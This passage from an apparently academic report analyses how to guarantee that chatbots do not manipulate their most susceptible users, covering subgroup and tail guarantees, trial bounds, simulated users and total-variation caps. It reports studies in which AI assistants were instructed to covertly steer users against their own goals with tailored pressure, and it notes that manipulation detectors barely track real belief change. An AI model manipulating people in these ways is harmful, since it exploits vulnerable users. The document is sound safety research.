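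The viewers, however, lose only a few minutes of football, whereas the 8,820 additional people harmed under B suffer the same harm as the 3,800 it spares. These people's objections look weak only beforehand, when the harm is still a small risk shared by 980,000 people. Afterwards, each person who has resigned in a panic has an equally strong complaint under either policy. When complaints are equally strong, Scanlon allows the choice to depend on how many people have them, which would favour A. Whether B is the fairer policy on his theory therefore depends on whether one judges risks in advance or harms once they have happened, and philosophers who share his general approach disagree about that.

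### Lists of groups

A subgroup guarantee needs a list of groups, which a company can take from discrimination law, from research on what makes people susceptible to manipulation, or from a search of its own data. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, set aside about a tenth of their data to look for groups whose preferences differed from the average, then fixed the list before testing anything on the rest. This precaution matters because anyone who searches long enough will find a group that did badly by chance.

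Existing groups can also help to choose α for a tail guarantee. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. To cover patients aged 50 or over of every race, they set α at 5 per cent, the share of the smallest such group. The model's error also varied significantly across groups defined by age and race together, so a list of groups defined by only one attribute at a time may miss important differences.

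Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show that a program can look fair on every group in such a list and still be unfair to people who belong to two of them. In their example, a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a program approves only the black men and white women. It approves half of all men, half of all women, half of black people and half of white people, but no black women. They call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

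Overlapping conditions could hide manipulation in the same way. Suppose 10 per cent of users are isolated, 10 per cent are in debt, and the two conditions are independent, so 1 per cent of users are both isolated and in debt. A chatbot has an effect of 20 per cent on these users and no effect on anyone else. Only a tenth of isolated users are in debt, so the average effect on isolated users is 2 per cent, and the average effect on users in debt is also 2 per cent. The chatbot therefore meets a cap of 5 per cent for each group, even though its effect on people in both groups is four times the cap.

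*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results for each attribute separately but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes. Nobody seems to have tested for the same pattern in chatbot manipulation.

A usable list has to define groups by features that people had before they talked to the chatbot, such as combinations of known conditions. If the list included every possible group, one of them would be all the users who did something harmful after talking to the chatbot, and the rate of harm in that group would be 100 per cent. Kearns and colleagues make a similar point about fairness, that one can accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

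Even then the list may be very long. Twenty conditions give more than a million combinations. According to Kearns and colleagues, the data needed grows only in proportion to the number of conditions, but the computation is a bigger obstacle. They prove that finding a group that a program treats unfairly is as hard as finding a rule that predicts certain outcomes better than chance, and no known fast method is guaranteed to do that. But ordinary machine learning often finds such rules in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to train classifiers on crime data so that false-alarm rates were roughly equal across a very large class of groups, defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes.

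Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test that needs no list of susceptible people. An auditor gives a platform's algorithm two invented users who differ in one respect, such as sexual orientation, and checks whether the resulting feeds are statistically distinguishable. They prove that, in the limit of long feeds, if the feeds are indistinguishable, nobody's decisions would reveal which one they had seen, however suggestible they were. This is a worst-case guarantee that requires no human model, but it guarantees only equal treatment. A chatbot that sent everyone the urgent message about resigning would pass. Cen and Shah also let the auditor tolerate failures on a small share of the pairs tested, which makes it a quantile guarantee over pairs of inputs. A single failing pair could represent thousands of real users.

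### Training for the worst-off group

The usual way of training on human ratings, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), maximises an average score. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that this systematically underserves groups with minority preferences. An alternative is to improve the result for whichever group currently has the worst one:

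choose π to minimise the maximum over g in G of E_g[loss].

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained image and text classifiers to do as well as possible on whichever group they handled worst. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs, where waterbirds usually appeared in front of water. An ordinarily trained model was right 97 per cent of the time overall but only 60 per cent of the time on its worst group. Training for the worst group barely helped on some tasks, because large models learned every training example perfectly but failed on new examples from that group. It worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or penalised complicated solutions. With early stopping, accuracy on the worst group of bird photographs rose to 86 per cent, while overall accuracy fell to 93 per cent.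 A company that checked a subgroup guarantee only on the users in its training data could get a very misleading result, because the model might still fail new users from the same subgroup.

Max-min RLHF applies the same idea to chatbots. It trains a separate model of each group's preferences and then maximises the lowest group's score. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated an early experiment on film reviews in which most people preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. Max-min RLHF served the minority about as well as the majority only when the minority made up at least 20 per cent of the data. Below that, there were too few examples to learn what the minority wanted. Their own method uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups share, and it won up to 20 per cent more comparisons than max-min RLHF. Still, a 20 per cent minority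 is ten times the size of the susceptible group in the two-policy example, and more than a hundred times the share of ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning.

Aiming only at the lowest score may not be the best way to raise it. *APPA* (2026) trained language models on the opinions of different groups. In its experiments, maximising the lowest group's score produced fairly equal scores, but both the lowest score and the average were lower than under a method that adjusted the groups' weights during training.

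Brodkey and colleagues deal with overlapping groups. A user who is both old and isolated, for example, belongs to two groups but can receive only one reply. Their method keeps a candidate policy for each group and gives each user a mixture of the candidates for their groups. Each time a user compares two replies, the method adjusts the candidates and their weights. The researchers prove that, with enough data, no fixed policy would be much more popular than the learned one within any listed group. The total number of users needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the group's share of the population, so a guarantee for a group with 0.15 per cent of users needs nearly 700 times as many users as one for the whole population.

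The experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on features such as age and coffee expertise. In the worst-served group, the best fixed choice of coffees was on average 1.08 times as good as what the group got under the paper's method, 1.28 times as good under a standard method that served everyone alike, and 1.12 times as good under random choice. The standard method raised average satisfaction compared with random choice but lowered it in several groups.

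Unlike coffee drinkers, who presumably know which coffee they like, manipulated users may prefer what harms them. When they do, training for the worst-off group can make things worse. In the earlier betting example, a chatbot that is honest with everyone gets 40 per cent approval from the small group that prefers encouragement. If it encourages that group and stays honest with the rest, the lowest approval rate in either group rises to 80 per cent. A chatbot trained to raise the lowest approval rate would therefore encourage the people it should protect. These methods reduce manipulation only if the score measures harm to the user, and none of the experiments above used such a score.

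### Training for the tail

Other researchers train language models to avoid rare, severe failures. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, and used a second model to score how harmful each reply was. The existing Safe RLHF method limits the average score. The new method compares the whole distribution of scores with the original model's, and developers can choose which part gets the most weight.

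When training put all the weight on the most harmful replies, the model gave safe replies 97 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the original model. Its worst replies were less harmful than those of Safe RLHF, but its average harm and helpfulness scores were worse. This is the same kind of trade-off as choosing policy B over policy A. A version that aimed at a single quantile had a much worse average and no clear improvement at that quantile. The scoring model that produced these results had also guided the training, so they are probably too favourable. When GPT-4o-mini judged replies to a separate set of harmful requests, the tail-trained model won 29 per cent of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25 per cent and tied the rest.

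The tail in this experiment consists of replies, not people. The same is true of the risk-averse training described in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which improves the worst share α of responses. Suppose one in a hundred of a chatbot's replies is harmful. The harmful replies could be spread evenly, so that each user gets about one per hundred replies, or they could all go to 1 per cent of users, who receive nothing else. The distribution of replies is the same in both cases, so this kind of training penalises both equally. To penalise the concentrated pattern more heavily, a developer would have to add up the harm for each user before taking the tail, and score each reply by its effect on the person who received it.

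## What experiments and simulated users can show about the most susceptible

A developer can't score a reply by its effect on the person who received it without knowing what that person would have done after a neutral answer. Once a user has received the urgent message about resigning, nobody can observe whether they would have resigned after a neutral answer instead. Sending them the neutral answer a week later doesn't help, because by then they have read the urgent message and may have acted on it. Statisticians call this inability to observe both outcomes for the same person the fundamental problem of causal inference.

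A randomised trial avoids the problem for groups. Researchers randomly assign some people to the chatbot and others to neutral answers, so that the groups are alike on average. The difference between the groups' harm rates then estimates the average of m. But this average would be the same, 0.498 percentage points, for policy A in the earlier example, which does most of its harm to a susceptible 2 per cent of users, and for a policy that added that much risk for every user.

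### Bounds on the share of people harmed

Suppose for now that each person's response to the chatbot and to the neutral answers is fixed. Let a be the share of people who do the harmful act only with the chatbot, b the share who do it only without the chatbot, c the share who do it either way, and d the share who never do it. The harm rates with and without the chatbot are

p1 = a + c and p0 = b + c.

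A trial measures p1 and p0, but the share of people harmed is a. Subtracting one rate from the other gives a − b = p1 − p0. Since b can't be negative, a is at least p1 − p0, and a can't be negative either. It also can't exceed p1, which includes it, or 1 − p0, which equals a + d. Therefore

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ a ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

If 10 per cent of people resign both with the chatbot and without it, the average effect is zero, but the chatbot may have harmed anywhere from none of its users to 10 per cent of them. The harm is zero if the same people would have resigned either way, and 10 per cent if the chatbot pushed a tenth of users into resigning and talked another tenth out of it. A larger trial would measure the two resignation rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

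The range is narrow when people rarely do the harmful act without the chatbot. If 10 per cent resign with the chatbot and 0.1 per cent without it, the chatbot harmed between 9.9 and 10 per cent. Researchers can therefore learn a lot from a trial about acts that people almost never do otherwise, such as sending their savings to a stranger. They can learn much less about relapsing into an addiction or leaving a partner, which many people do without a chatbot.

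The bounds still hold when people's responses are less predictable, as they are in real life. If each person has one probability of doing the harmful act with the chatbot and another without it, the same bounds apply to the average of max(m, 0), which stops benefits from cancelling harms. A trial therefore gives only a range for this average. To be sure that it is no more than 5 per cent, a company would normally have to keep the total harm rate with the chatbot at or below 5 per cent, counting people who would have done the harmful act anyway.

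### What personal characteristics add

Kallus tightens these bounds by applying them separately to people who share the same recorded characteristics, x, and then averaging:

average of max(0, p1(x) − p0(x)) ≤ a ≤ average of min(p1(x), 1 − p0(x)).

Suppose again that 10 per cent of people resign in both groups, but the researchers had asked everyone beforehand how they slept. Among the half who slept badly, 18 per cent resign with the chatbot and 2 per cent without it. Among the half who slept well, 2 per cent resign with the chatbot and 18 per cent without it. The lower bound on the share of people harmed is now the average of 16 (18 minus 2) and 0, which is 8 per cent, and the upper bound is the average of 18 and 2, which is 10 per cent. So the chatbot harmed at least 8 per cent of people, even though its average effect is zero.

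Data on people's characteristics can also show that a chatbot harmed no one. If the people who resign are exactly those who said beforehand that they would, both in the group with the chatbot and in the group without it, the upper bound falls to zero. However, Kallus proves that the data give an exact answer only in extreme cases like this one, where for practically every combination of characteristics, either everyone or no one does the harmful act in at least one of the two groups. The age and personality questions in existing manipulation trials predict responses far too weakly to meet this condition.

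A tail guarantee raises a similar problem. It is tempting to compare the worst 5 per cent of outcomes with the chatbot to the worst 5 per cent without it. This fails because they may be different people, as Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, points out. Kallus instead estimates the average effect for each combination of characteristics and takes the tail of those averages. In the present notation,

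CVaR_α(m) ≥ CVaR_α(E[m | x]).

The true tail is at least as bad as the measured one because it covers every group of the required size, not only those that the recorded characteristics can define. If researchers recorded only age and sex in a trial of policy A, and neither was related to susceptibility, the measured 5 per cent tail would be 0.498 points, compared with a true figure of 8.06.

A trial can therefore show that a chatbot breaks a tail guarantee, but showing that it meets one requires an assumption about how much similar people differ. If nobody's effect exceeds the average for people like them by more than some amount, the true tail exceeds the measured one by at most that amount. Kallus also gives a limit based on the typical spread of effects among similar people:

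gap ≤ (average standard deviation of m among people with the same x) / 2α.

At α = 5 per cent, a spread of 1 percentage point allows a gap of up to 10 points. Researchers can estimate a maximum for the spread from the outcomes, but for harms that either happen or don't, that maximum is usually too high to be useful. If 10 per cent of people in both groups do the harmful act and the recorded characteristics explain none of the variation, this method gives a maximum gap of 600 points, even though no effect can exceed 100.

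The part that needs no such assumption can still be useful. Kallus applied the method to a hypothetical change in French job-search counselling and found that the change would bring a small average benefit but harm a substantial part of the population.

### How many people a trial would need

A trial in which nobody comes to harm sounds reassuring. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of seeing no harm among n people is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

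p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

The table applies this to trials in which 0.15 per cent of participants have some rare vulnerability and nobody comes to harm.

| Participants | Upper limit on harm rate, everyone | Expected number of vulnerable participants | Upper limit on harm rate, vulnerable participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 | 18% |
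| 100,000 | 0.003% | 150 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1,500 | 0.2% |

A chatbot that harmed 18 per cent of vulnerable people and nobody else could still pass a test with 10,000 participants, even though the overall limit is only 0.03 per cent. The 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users with signs of suicidal planning are about as rare as the vulnerable people in this example, and a harm rate of 18 per cent among them would mean more than 200,000 people harmed.

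Recruiting vulnerable people directly requires far fewer participants than random sampling. To bring the upper limit for this group down to 1 per cent, researchers would need to recruit 299 vulnerable people directly or about 200,000 people at random. Some vulnerable people would come to harm without the chatbot, so the trial would also need a comparison group. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 5 to 10 per cent, it would need about 430 vulnerable people in each group. Finding enough people for both groups through random sampling would take roughly 575,000 participants.

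Researchers usually choose a sample size that can detect an average effect. Sabour and colleagues, for example, calculated that they needed at least 27 people for each combination of topic and chatbot version. Even if they had screened nobody out, there would have been a 70 per cent chance that none of their 233 participants came from a group that makes up 0.15 per cent of the population.

### People whom ethical screening removes

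Sabour and colleagues excluded minors and anyone who was mentally or physically ill or undergoing treatment. Participants discussed an invented person's problem, using a query the researchers had written. A participant who was in debt, for example, would have chosen a fitness tracker for a fictional shopper with a fictional budget. Afterwards, the researchers explained the deception and told participants which options had been best.

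These precautions were reasonable in an experiment that tried to steer people towards harmful choices, but they mean that the trial's large effects were measured in fairly healthy adults with nothing at stake. Of the 326 people who registered, 72 also dropped out on their own after the opening questionnaire, and people who are exhausted or distressed seem more likely than most to give up on an hour-long study.

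Excluding a small group from a trial can remove most of the harm from the results. If a trial of policy A screened out the susceptible 2 per cent, the measured average effect would be 0.1 points instead of 0.498. The trial would also give no information about the effect on the people it excluded, which could be anything up to 100 points. The average over all users could then be as high as 2.1 points, and the 5 per cent tail as high as 40.

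A more acceptable experiment would recruit vulnerable people who already use a chatbot and give a random half of them a version with stronger safeguards. This would estimate how much more harm the ordinary version causes than the safer one, without exposing anyone to more risk than they had already taken on. Medical researchers studied smoking in a similar way, never assigning anyone to take it up but choosing smokers at random to receive help with quitting. The chatbot experiment would still be difficult, because a person in acute psychosis may be unable to give valid consent, and researchers who saw a participant in danger would have to step in, which would prevent some of the harm they were trying to measure.

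### Simulated users

Most researchers who want to study vulnerable people without endangering them use simulated users, played by language models. A researcher can create thousands of simulated users with a rare condition. They can also copy one mid-conversation and give the copies different replies, which solves the fundamental problem of causal inference for the simulated person. Repeating this many times would give m(π, h) for that h. The result applies to real people only if they would react the same way.

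In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested how simulated users respond to manipulation. To simulate the users, they gave language models short personality descriptions and eight decisions, ranging from what to eat for lunch to whether to report wrongdoing at work. They instructed a fifth of the AI assistants to steer the user towards a decision that contradicted the user's goals. These assistants tailored their tactics to each user. When one user wanted to report unethical behaviour, the assistant praised his father's integrity, warned him that he might lose his job, and reminded him that he had a dog to feed.

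Without a plan, the malicious assistants got simulated users to accept their advice 2 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent if the assistant could reply a second time. When the assistants planned their strategy first, these figures rose to 15 and 36 per cent. Pi and colleagues conclude that longer conversations make users more vulnerable, but their longer conversations had only one extra reply, and they did not compare any of the simulated reactions with those of real people. They acknowledge that simulated users don't capture the complexity of human thinking and emotion.

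There is some reason to doubt simulated users' reactions to manipulation. They often pointed it out when an assistant openly opposed their goals. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, between 76 and 87 per cent of the real people who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful, depending on the version and the subject. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a language model trained to recognise manipulation may be a poor stand-in for a person who doesn't recognise it. Simulated users could also be more susceptible than real people, because language models tend to agree with what they read. In the targeting experiments by Williams and colleagues, the researchers' instructions largely determined how the simulated users reacted.

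### Realistic messages and realistic reactions

The most detailed simulation of vulnerable users comes from Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play people prone to depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment (which involves a strong fear of abandonment). Each simulated user also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or becoming close to the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total, lasting up to ten exchanges each. Another language model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

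Among simulated users with mental health conditions, scores were highest for those prone to psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Scores were significantly lower for mentally healthy simulated users with the same six aims. Concern also rose as conversations went on. The researchers call the pattern a *vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop*, in which a chatbot's ordinary supportiveness worsens the user's particular problem. For example, agreement may comfort someone who is sad but can strengthen the beliefs of someone who sees hidden threats in everyday events.

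Weilnhammer and colleagues also rewound simulated conversations to the first reply that scored at least 7, replaced it with a safer one, and let both versions continue. The chatbot's replies over the next five exchanges were about 0.4 points less concerning after the safer reply. Rewriting the user's message to be calmer also made the chatbot's next reply less concerning. The scores therefore depend on how the simulated user behaves, so an unrealistic user can make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

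To check the simulation, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. They gave the users' messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism, and only 1 per cent of their ratings were "clearly artificial". Their ratings of how unsafe the replies were correlated at 0.49 with the language model's and at 0.41 with each other's. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and spacing, and 0 would be no relation.) This supports using the language model as a rater, though it also shows how much the doctors disagreed. None of the doctors who named a specialty was a psychiatrist, but a psychiatrist on the research team separately rated 270 whole conversations and agreed fairly well with the model.

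The doctors judged whether they could imagine a real person sending each message. That is a weaker test than whether a person with psychosis *would* have sent it after reading the chatbot's previous reply. A simulated user could write believable messages and still be much too easy or hard to influence. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they did not calibrate the profiles to real patients.

They describe their results as a minimum level of risk, because real patients are more varied than 30 profiles. This is reasonable for which kinds of failure exist but not for how often they happen, because the simulated users were told to draw out unsafe replies, which few patients try to do. The tests also used the underlying models without the memory and extra safeguards of the consumer products, which could raise or lower the risk.

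### Tests in which the user never reacts

Researchers can avoid simulating reactions by judging only whether a reply would be safe for a given person to follow. Kempermann and colleagues did this by comparing ratings made with and without a user profile. The profiles described hypothetical people, with only three for each level of vulnerability in each topic. Because the test includes no reactions, researchers don't have to validate any, but they also can't use it to measure m.

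The same researchers also tested whether users would get safer replies by describing their circumstances. They asked 100 people per topic which facts about themselves they would be most likely to mention to a chatbot, and asked professionals which facts mattered most for safe advice. They then added one, three or five of these facts to the questions. For highly vulnerable users, the safety rating rose from about 3 to almost 4 out of 7, still about a point below the rating given without the profile. Whose ranking the researchers used made little difference, because the lists largely overlapped. In health topics, an average of 4.5 of the top five facts were the same.

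People may not act as they say they would. Someone might say in a survey that they would tell a chatbot about their debts, then leave them out when asking it about a loan. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* avoids this problem by assuming that the model already knows the user's profile. Its results therefore don't cover people who don't disclose their condition, some of whom may be among the most vulnerable.

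### Predictions compared with real changes in belief

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) compared predicted reactions with real ones. They recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK to ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, either beneficial or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. Before and after talking to it, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. Four language models then read each conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second.

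The predicted and actual changes had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46, clearly better than chance. However, the models' predictions were off by 14 to 17 points, about as much as a forecast that nobody would change. That forecast would have been off by nearly 16 points, the average amount by which participants' ratings moved in either direction. Some of the models' error was unavoidable, since a person who rates the same statement twice on a 100-point scale will often give two different numbers.

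Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores improved DeepSeek-V3.1's predictions, but slightly worsened or barely changed the other models' correlations. Makers of simulated users usually define them by this kind of profile. If a model can't use a real person's profile to predict how much they will change, it probably can't use an invented one to play a person who is especially easy to change. However, the profiles did not include conditions such as psychosis or exhaustion, which might matter more than personality.

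Predictions of this quality would understate how far the most susceptible people move. Suppose changes in belief follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22 points, about the figure in this study. The 5 per cent of people who moved most towards the chatbot's position would then have moved about 45 points more than average. If a developer used a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual changes to pick out the 5 per cent most likely to move, those people would have moved only about 21 points more than average. This is an example of Kallus's inequality, with the prediction as the recorded characteristic.

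Shen and colleagues also tested several existing methods for detecting manipulative or persuasive text, and found that the methods' scores were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. The best method, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with belief change. Pi and colleagues similarly found that assistants that planned their tactics received lower manipulation scores, yet users accepted their advice more often. A low score from a manipulation detector is therefore poor evidence that m is small.

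Even this comparison leaves out much of what a simulated user has to do, because the models read conversations in which a real person had written the user's messages. A simulated user has to write those messages too, and an early mistake changes the rest of the conversation. The change in a participant's rating is also not the same as m, because the participant might also have changed their mind after a neutral conversation. Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme or high-stakes harms, so they tested the predictions only on ordinary disagreements.

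### Validating simulations of excluded people

Simulated users provide better evidence that a chatbot is unsafe than that it is safe. If a chatbot helps a simulated user with mania to plan a reckless investment, a real person could send the same messages. The reply is worth fixing even if the simulation is wrong about what the user would do next. But if 10,000 simulated users come to no harm, the upper limit of 0.03 per cent on the rate of harm applies only to people who behave as the simulation does. Running another million conversations without harm would lower that limit but would not make the simulation more realistic.

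Researchers can validate simulated users against the healthy adults who take part in trials, but they most need simulations for the people whom trials exclude. A simulation that predicts how a rested engineer responds to flattery may be badly wrong about someone who hasn't slept for three nights, and an ethics committee would reject the trial that would reveal the error.

Researchers could partly check simulated users against the chat logs of people who have already come to harm. They could give a simulated user the first half of a log and compare its next messages with what the person wrote. They could do the same with logs from people who had similar conditions and stayed well, to make sure that the simulation doesn't predict harm for everyone. This would test how well the simulation predicts reactions to the replies that people received, but not to neutral replies.

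## Whether a guarantee for every possible user permits any influence

Neither trials nor simulated users can yet show how the most susceptible people respond to a chatbot. A cautious developer might therefore put every conceivable way of responding into H, the set of human models that a guarantee covers. A worst-case guarantee over this H would protect everyone, including the people whom trials exclude, but it would also prevent the chatbot from doing almost anything that the baseline doesn't already do.

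### The largest effect on any possible user

Suppose a pupil asks a tutoring chatbot why the seasons change, and the chatbot explains that the Earth's axis is tilted. The baseline is silence. For a single exchange, a human model gives the probability of the harmful act after each possible reply, and H contains every way of assigning those probabilities. One model in H therefore describes a person who does the harmful act with probability 1 after this explanation and probability 0 after anything else, including silence, so the effect m on this person is 1. The argument doesn't depend on what the explanation says. If the chatbot added a warning or moved a comma, H would still contain a model of a person who does the harmful act only after that exact version.

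Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the general result has to allow for many possible replies. Let P(y) be the probability that the chatbot gives reply y, Q(y) the probability that the baseline gives it, and h(y) the probability that person h does the harmful act after reading it. Then

m(π, h) = the sum over all replies y of [P(y) − Q(y)] × h(y).

The worst possible person has h(y) = 1 for every reply that the chatbot gives more often than the baseline does, and h(y) = 0 for every other reply. All the positive terms then count in full and the negative ones disappear, so no other person can have a larger effect. What remains is the *total variation distance* between the two sets of probabilities:

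The total variation distance between two probability distributions over replies, TV(P, Q), is the sum of P(y) − Q(y) over the replies y for which P(y) > Q(y). This equals half the sum of |P(y) − Q(y)| over all replies.

The sum of absolute differences is halved because it counts each shift in probability twice. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the chatbot is more likely than the baseline to give some replies, it must be less likely to give others by the same total amount. The distance is 0 if the chatbot and the baseline behave identically and 1 if they never give the same reply. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) states this standard result for any function with values between 0 and 1, which includes a human model for one exchange.

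In the invented example below, a user asks whether to resign.

| Reply | Baseline | Chatbot | Difference | Worst possible user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the contracts first | 50% | 40% | −10 | never resigns |
| Talk to someone you trust | 30% | 20% | −10 | never resigns |
| Write down what you would miss | 20% | 25% | +5 | always resigns |
| Sleep on it | 0% | 15% | +15 | always resigns |

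The worst possible user has a 40 per cent chance of resigning after talking to the chatbot and a 20 per cent chance after the baseline. The effect is 20 percentage points, equal to the total variation distance, although all four replies are sensible.

The result extends to whole conversations if the human model also describes what the person writes. The largest effect is then the distance between the two systems' conversations with the user for whom they differ most. Asking questions before giving advice doesn't help the chatbot, because H contains people who would answer every question identically but react to the advice in opposite ways.

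### What a cap of 1 per cent allows

A worst-case guarantee over this H holds exactly when the total variation distance is no more than τ. It follows from a definition in *A Short Review of Ergodicity and Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Estimators* (2021) that this distance is the share of occasions on which the chatbot's reply differs from the baseline's when the two are matched as closely as possible. If τ is 1 per cent, a developer could build any permitted chatbot by replacing the baseline's reply on at most one occasion in a hundred.

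A tutor that always answers has a distance of 1 from a baseline of silence, so it fails at every cap below 100 per cent. To meet a cap of 1 per cent, it would have to ignore 99 questions out of 100.

If the guarantee covers a whole conversation, the allowance applies to all its messages together. Suppose a chatbot has a 1 per cent chance, at each message, of writing something that the baseline would never write. The probability that it does so at least once in a hundred messages is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, which is also the distance from the baseline. To keep that distance at 1 per cent, the chatbot could depart from the baseline in only about one message in 10,000.

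Choosing a neutral answer as the baseline may not help much, because the distance does not measure how similar two replies are. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) gives the example of two distributions, each concentrated on a single point, whose distance is 1 whenever the points differ, even if they are very close together. A tutor that always adds one comma to the baseline's answer would therefore fail as badly as one that always gives bad advice.

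The cap also limits good influence, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the act is harmful. A chatbot that meets a cap of 1 per cent for every possible user can't raise anyone's chance of doing anything by more than 1 percentage point. If 10 per cent of people in a crisis would call a helpline after the baseline's reply, at most 11 per cent would call after talking to the chatbot, however good its advice. Oberman counts the loss of helpful influence as a drawback of capping how much a person relies on an adviser.

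Oberman measures total variation distance on what the person does, which is less strict than measuring it on what the adviser writes. Someone who follows advice 5 per cent of the time departs from their usual behaviour by at most 5 per cent in any round, even if the adviser never writes what the baseline would have written. However, a flattering message that recommends what the person was going to do anyway has a distance of zero, but it can make them more likely to follow the next piece of advice. The stricter measure is useful here because it would detect that the message differs from the baseline.

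### Silence and the warning example

When the baseline is silence, a silent chatbot meets every cap because it has no effect relative to that baseline. But it also fails to help someone who needed an answer. A developer might try to protect such people by capping the total probability of harm, P(harmful act | π, h), instead of the increase over a baseline.

Suppose a user asks how to take a new heart drug, and the chatbot can either warn them about side effects or say nothing. The warning would frighten one person into stopping the drug. Another person would combine the drug with a dangerous medicine unless warned. If the chatbot gives the warning with probability w, the first person is harmed with probability w and the second with probability 1 − w. These risks add up to 1, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. Warning half the time gives each person a 50 per cent risk, and no policy does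 better for whichever person is worse off.

Having more possible replies can increase the risk to the person most at risk. Suppose there are k possible replies and k people, and each person is safe after only one reply, which is different for each person. Their chances of staying safe add up to 1, so at least one person has a risk of at least 1 − 1/k. With ten replies, that is at least 90 per cent.

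A guarantee on absolute harm would fail over the full H anyway, because H includes people who do the harmful act whatever the chatbot writes. The warning example is more troubling because there is a safe reply for each person in it, and because people like them exist. Real reactions are less certain than in the example, but the conflict remains. Suppose a warning raises the first person's risk from 5 to 30 per cent and lowers the second person's from 40 to 5 per cent. Giving the warning about 58 per cent of the time minimises the higher of the two risks, and leaves both people with a risk of nearly 20 per cent. No policy can meet a lower cap, even if H contains only these two people.

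This assumes that the chatbot can't tell the two people apart. If the first person mentions having given up an earlier drug out of fear, the chatbot could word the warning differently for them. But if H contains every possible response, another person in H always mentions the same thing and needs the original warning.

Measuring harm against a baseline avoids the conflict only by deciding whose harm counts. If the baseline is silence, the warning harms the first person and silence harms nobody. If the baseline is the warning, silence harms the second person and the warning harms nobody, even though both people react the same way as before.

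### Bob's two possible selves

A similar result holds for a single person whose preferences can change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when its actions can change them. They started from the *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of decisions made in steps. At each step, the system takes an action, the situation changes with certain probabilities, and a fixed reward function scores the result.

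Their *dynamic-reward* version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change both θ and the outside world. An action can therefore have several scores, one for each state the person might be in.

A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every one of these possible selves rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

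EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Each self judges the whole interaction, including the time that the person spends in other states.

In the main example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. If it stops showing them, he returns to his original views. His two possible selves score each step as follows.

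| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows the theories on a share f of the steps, Bob as he is scores the steps 10 − 110f on average. This is below 10 whenever f is above zero, so he rejects every policy except inaction. The conspiracy theorist thinks inaction is the worst possible policy, but he can't reject it because the test compares each policy with inaction. Inaction is therefore the only policy that passes, just as silence passes when the baseline is silence.

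An alternative is to score each step by Bob's preferences at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing then scores 30, while showing him the theories at every step scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximised this score would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including this one and a version of unambiguous desirability, and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious.

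The caution has a real drawback. In another of their examples, an AI personal trainer can encourage a woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the encouragement when she is tired, but she is glad of it once she has energy. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, so the test forbids the encouragement. Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana and the conspiracy theories to stay hidden, but no rule that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently.

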